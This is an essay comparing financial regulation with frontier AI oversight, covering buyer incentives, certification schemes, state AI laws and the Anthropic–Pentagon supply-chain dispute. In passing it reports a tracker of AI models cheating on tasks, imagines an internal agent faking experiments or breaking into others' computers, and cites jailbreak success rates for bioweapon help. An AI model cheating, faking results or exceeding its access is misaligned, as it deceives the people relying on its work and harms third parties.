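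If safety includes doing a task honestly, the usefulness claim is nearly true by definition. The claim is much less obvious for safeguards that stop people from using a model to make weapons. In Gray Swan's tests of these safeguards, single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. An ordinary customer gains nothing from the lower rate, but these safeguards matter for the permission and disaster claims.

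The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models. This doesn't show that safety and capability are complements, because a company with more money and better researchers could lead in both even if each project took staff from the other. A better test would be to take one model at several levels of capability, train a version at each level to cheat less, and see whether customers would pay more for that training as capability rose.

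The tracker could also eventually help test the trust claim. InternetUA reports that it is meant partly to help businesses judge the risk of using a particular model. Gray Swan launched it on 1 December 2026, too recently to have affected sales. If businesses care about cheating, Gemini 3.8 Flash should lose customers to models of similar price and ability that cheat less. If it doesn't, businesses may not have seen the results, or may already check the model's work themselves.

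## Which lessons from finance apply to frontier AI?

Finance is a good guide to how firms buy AI for ordinary work, where the buyer loses money if the product fails, but a poor guide to disasters that would mainly hurt other people and to models that an AI company uses itself. The table compares the two industries on six conditions and shows how the comparison affects each of the four claims about safety and capability: usefulness, trust, permission and disaster.

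| Condition | Finance | Frontier AI | Effect on the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the buyer bear the harm? | Usually, unless a law moves the loss | Yes for errors in the buyer's own work, no for weapons or cyberattacks | Strengthens usefulness and trust for errors; weakens trust for the rest |
| Can buyers observe safety? | Poorly, though licences and fraud figures help | Hardly, without outside tests | Weakens trust |
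| Do tests predict behaviour in use? | Fairly well while conditions stay the same | Less well, because one model does many jobs | Weakens trust and permission |
| Are failures small and frequent enough to learn from? | Yes for fraud, no for banking crises | Yes for errors and cheating, no for catastrophes | Strengthens usefulness; leaves the disaster claim untested |
| Do rules reach all suppliers? | Many, but business moves to the others | Only some developers | Weakens permission and disaster |
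| Can money make up for a loss? | Usually | Yes for a wrong payment, no for mass deaths | Strengthens trust for small losses; weakens disaster as a motive for companies |

### Why the conditions matter

A bank loses its own money when its lending model misjudges borrowers, so it has a reason to pay for a better model. A firm that buys an AI bookkeeping agent also loses money when the agent makes mistakes, so it has the same reason to pay for a better one. But the buyer gains little from safeguards against misuse of AI for weapons or cyberattacks, so a developer could earn a deserved reputation for reliability and still neglect those safeguards.

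Even a powerful buyer may be unable to judge how safe a model is. The US Defense Department gave Anthropic a security clearance after 18 months of vetting. In a later lawsuit, it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department's remaining objection was that it did not trust the company. If buyers cannot tell which models are safer, they will pay only for average safety, as in the market for used cars, and the safest developer will earn nothing extra for its safety.

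A bank can check a credit model against past loans, but tests help less when one model does thousands of different jobs. At the Bank of England's roundtables, several participants said that the traditional emphasis on how a model's inputs lead to its outputs did not suit complex AI. They wanted more testing and monitoring of what the whole system does. Until such tests prove reliable, a certificate or permit based on them may give more assurance than is justified.

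Card fraud is so common that a regulator can see a small improvement within a year. Catastrophes are too rare to track this way. If developers released 50 major AI models without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be almost 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the risk was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. Smaller failures can provide some of the missing evidence if they have the same causes as large ones. The UK government therefore wants financial firms to pool reports of AI incidents and near misses, without naming the firm involved.

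Gaps in the rules matter more for AI than for most financial products, because one careless developer could cause a disaster that closes the whole industry. California's legislature acknowledged such a gap in its own law, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The gap could support the claim that safety rules speed adoption by building trust if buyers knew which developers the rules covered and preferred them.

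Compensation also works less well when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would cost $500 billion, but the company that caused it could pay only $50 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company expects to pay only $0.5 billion. A $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it for the public, but it would cost the company twice what it expects to save. Liability therefore gives the company far too little reason to prevent the disaster, even though it gives a bank good reason to prevent card fraud.

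### When a bank buys AI

The comparison is strongest when a bank buys AI for its own work. The bank bears many of the losses, employs people who test models, and can usually refund a customer. Its regulators may have no authority over the AI company, but its duties reach the company through the contract. For a fraud-detection model, the bank might turn its duties into terms like these:

| The bank's duty | What it asks the supplier for |
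|---|---|
| Report a serious data breach within 36 hours | Notice of any breach within 12 hours |
| Validate the model before using it | Documentation, test results and access for the bank's own tests |
| Validate it again after a material change | A month's notice of updates, and use of the old version meanwhile |
| Keep working if the model fails | Help with moving to another supplier |

Once a supplier has built a system for notifying banks of updates, it can offer the same service to hospitals at little extra cost. A rule that covers only banks could therefore make AI more dependable for other buyers.

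Negotiating these terms takes time, especially with suppliers that have never sold to a bank. Some participants in the Bank of England's roundtables thought the market would eventually settle on minimum standards, but at a cost to firms in the meantime. Several suggested that the Bank bring the two industries together to agree on those standards. A taskforce of firms and authorities has already published a "Shared Responsibility Model", an agreed structure for managing security risks between AI suppliers and financial firms, according to Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

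A bank can insist on its terms only if it is willing to switch vendors. The UK government says British banks have no viable option but to rely on a few global AI and cloud providers. Almost none of the banks in ProSight's survey had dropped a vendor because it explained its product badly. Switching may get harder as banks build AI agents into their core processes.

Britain's Treasury can bring suppliers this powerful under financial regulators' oversight by designating them "critical third parties". Breeden told a parliamentary committee that it had designated none by April 2026. The committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of the year, and the government's July plan also recommends moving faster.

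Regulators left agentic AI out of their April guidance, so American banks have fewer specific requirements to pass on to suppliers of AI agents. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that a group of attorneys general wants Congress to add requirements.

### One certificate instead of many checks

The certification scheme in the UK government's plan would be voluntary and run by the industry. An assessor would examine a supplier's transparency, cybersecurity, reliability and data protection once, on behalf of all banks, using standards based on the assessments firms already carry out. Regulators might later accept a certificate as evidence that a bank had done its basic checks, but each bank would remain responsible for how it used the model.

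The scheme could save a lot of staff time. If 40 banks each buy from the same 10 suppliers, they carry out 400 assessments. If each takes 30 staff days, 20 for the basics and 10 for the bank's own use of the product, the total is 12,000 days. Under the scheme, an assessor could spend 100 days on the basics for each supplier, five times as long as any bank spends now. That would take 1,000 days, and the banks' own 10-day checks would take another 4,000, for a total of 5,000 days.

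The scheme could therefore lower compliance costs and give buyers information they could not get alone. But if the assessor misses a fault, all 40 banks miss it. If suppliers choose and pay their assessors, the assessors may be reluctant to fail them. The agencies that rated mortgage bonds before 2008 had the same problem. A certificate can also go out of date when the supplier updates the model. And if the certificate records only a pass, it gives suppliers no reason to exceed the standard.

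### Inside the company that built the model

AI companies use their own models to write software and do research, sometimes before selling them. No outside customer has to trust the model at that stage, so the trust claim does not apply. The usefulness claim still applies, because a company whose agent fakes an experiment wastes its own time and money. But the company may not pay for the damage if the agent breaks into somebody else's computers.

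Financial regulators oversee firms' internal use of technology. The Market Access Rule covers trades a broker makes with its own money, and guidance on model risk covers models that customers never see. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, takes a step in this direction. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a large developer's published safety framework must address the risks of using its models internally. The developer must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from such use (Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026)).

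A company's summary of its own assessment is much weaker than independent validation. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research. This is closer to a check before use, but Anthropic decides how long to wait and what would justify stopping. Outsiders also have no measure of how much frontier AI companies use AI internally, so they could not tell whether a rule had slowed adoption.

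### Catastrophes that would hurt the public

If a failure would harm only bystanders, buyers have no reason of their own to pay for protection, as in the earlier adoption model in which the user's loss was zero. Finance has long had a similar problem. Deposit insurance removes most savers' reason to care whether their bank is sound, so governments require banks to hold capital against losses instead of waiting for customers to demand it.

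Adoption is also the wrong measure of a safety rule's success. After the Market Access Rule, trading fell but investors paid less to trade. Similarly, a rule that delayed a powerful model by a month could be well worth it if it removed even a small chance of catastrophe. The finance studies cannot be used to estimate that chance or to tell whether a particular rule would reduce it, but they give a reason to doubt that customers will solve the problem by choosing safer suppliers.

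### When a buyer rejects the supplier's limits

In 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. The Department had been using Claude and in July 2025 had signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Department asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

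Amodei told the Department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a risk or use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused and offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

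The government's case is that a military cannot depend on a supplier that may object to a lawful operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memo in which a senior official noted that Anthropic could change the model and its safeguards. The official also cited an executive's questions about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding. In court, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) similarly argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product.

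Anthropic replies that it stated its limits openly and that the Department could have bought from another company. The limits on military use were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the Department used Claude.

Two courts have ruled on two separate designations, under different laws:

- On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the company did not meet that law's definition of a supply-chain risk.
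- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a broader 2018 law. The majority held that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at subversion and deceit, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions.

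The second designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

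The dispute counts against a simple version of the trust claim, because Anthropic kept its limits and lost a large customer. The buyer was not among the people the limits might protect, such as Americans under surveillance. The case also weakens the permission claim, because a government penalised a developer for keeping restrictions the developer considered necessary for safety. The dissenting judge warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice. But the Defense Department is an unusual customer, and one dispute does not show how businesses respond to such limits.

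Banks have a milder version of the Department's worry, because a supplier can change or withdraw a model they depend on. They normally deal with this through notice periods and plans for switching. They also have more reason than the Department to respect a supplier's limits, because their supervisors tell them to control the risk of using a sound model for the wrong purpose.

### Three state laws

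California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of frontier AI. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on their models and disclose critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

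Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day but also requires a yearly independent third-party audit from 2028 (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). The audit requirement applies above the same revenue threshold, and fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

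| Kind of requirement | Finance | The state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | Bank charters and licences | No licence, though large developers register in New York |
| Checks before use | Independent validation | The developer's own risk assessment and published report |
| Limits during use | Caps on orders and credit | The developer chooses its own safeguards |
| Liability | Refunds for fraud | Fines, not a scheme to compensate victims |
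| Documents and reports | Breach reports within 36 hours | Incident reports within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois |

The laws rely mostly on documents and reports, the part of financial regulation that most easily turns into mere paperwork. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from disclosure to independent verification. But the audit checks compliance, so its nearest equivalent in a bank is internal audit, not model validation.

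### What finance predicts about these laws

Experience in finance suggests that the laws will hardly slow AI adoption. They impose mostly fixed costs on companies that can afford them. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.02 per cent for one with $25 billion. Developers do not have to wait for a regulator to approve each model, so they face no queue like the one for a bank's validators. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois law, reported in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, also suggests that a leading developer does not expect the law to do much harm.

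The effect on trust will probably be small too, at least until the audits begin. A careless developer can publish a framework almost as easily as a careful developer can, so buyers learn little from it. An outside audit is more credible, and banks may welcome one because they need evidence about their suppliers. But a compliance audit can miss the control that matters, as Knight Capital's own review did. The SEC fined Knight four times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

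Banks' purchasing records would test these predictions better than a comparison of states, because developers sell the same models nationwide. Crowell & Moring says the three laws have in effect created a national standard. Researchers could measure how long a bank takes to go from first contact with a supplier to first live use of its model, and compare developers above and below the $500 million threshold, before and after January 2027 and January 2028. If the audits build trust, that time should fall more for audited developers, and banks should start giving those developers' models more important work. The comparison would be rough, since few developers are near the threshold and the larger ones may be improving faster anyway.

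Illinois also sets requirements for publishing audit results. If an audit criticised one developer, researchers could check whether its customers moved to rivals with similar models and prices. To measure delay, they would need the developers' records of when each model finished training, when staff began using it and when it went on sale.

### Is finance the wrong comparison?

The best evidence from finance concerns losses that are small, frequent and easy to refund, such as those in card payments. The worst risks from AI look more like the 2008 financial crisis, when closely supervised banks failed together in ways they had modelled as nearly impossible. Someone who learned about regulation from card payments might assume that AI's failures will also be small enough to fix afterwards, and could discover the mistake too late to correct it.

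This is a good objection to using fraud statistics to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. But finance still shows that firms take more care over losses they bear themselves, and that business moves to suppliers a rule doesn't cover. Those findings are a reason not to rely on customers to prevent catastrophes. Lawmakers are already borrowing audits and incident reports for AI, so it would be a mistake to ignore how banks and brokers have complied with such rules without becoming much safer.
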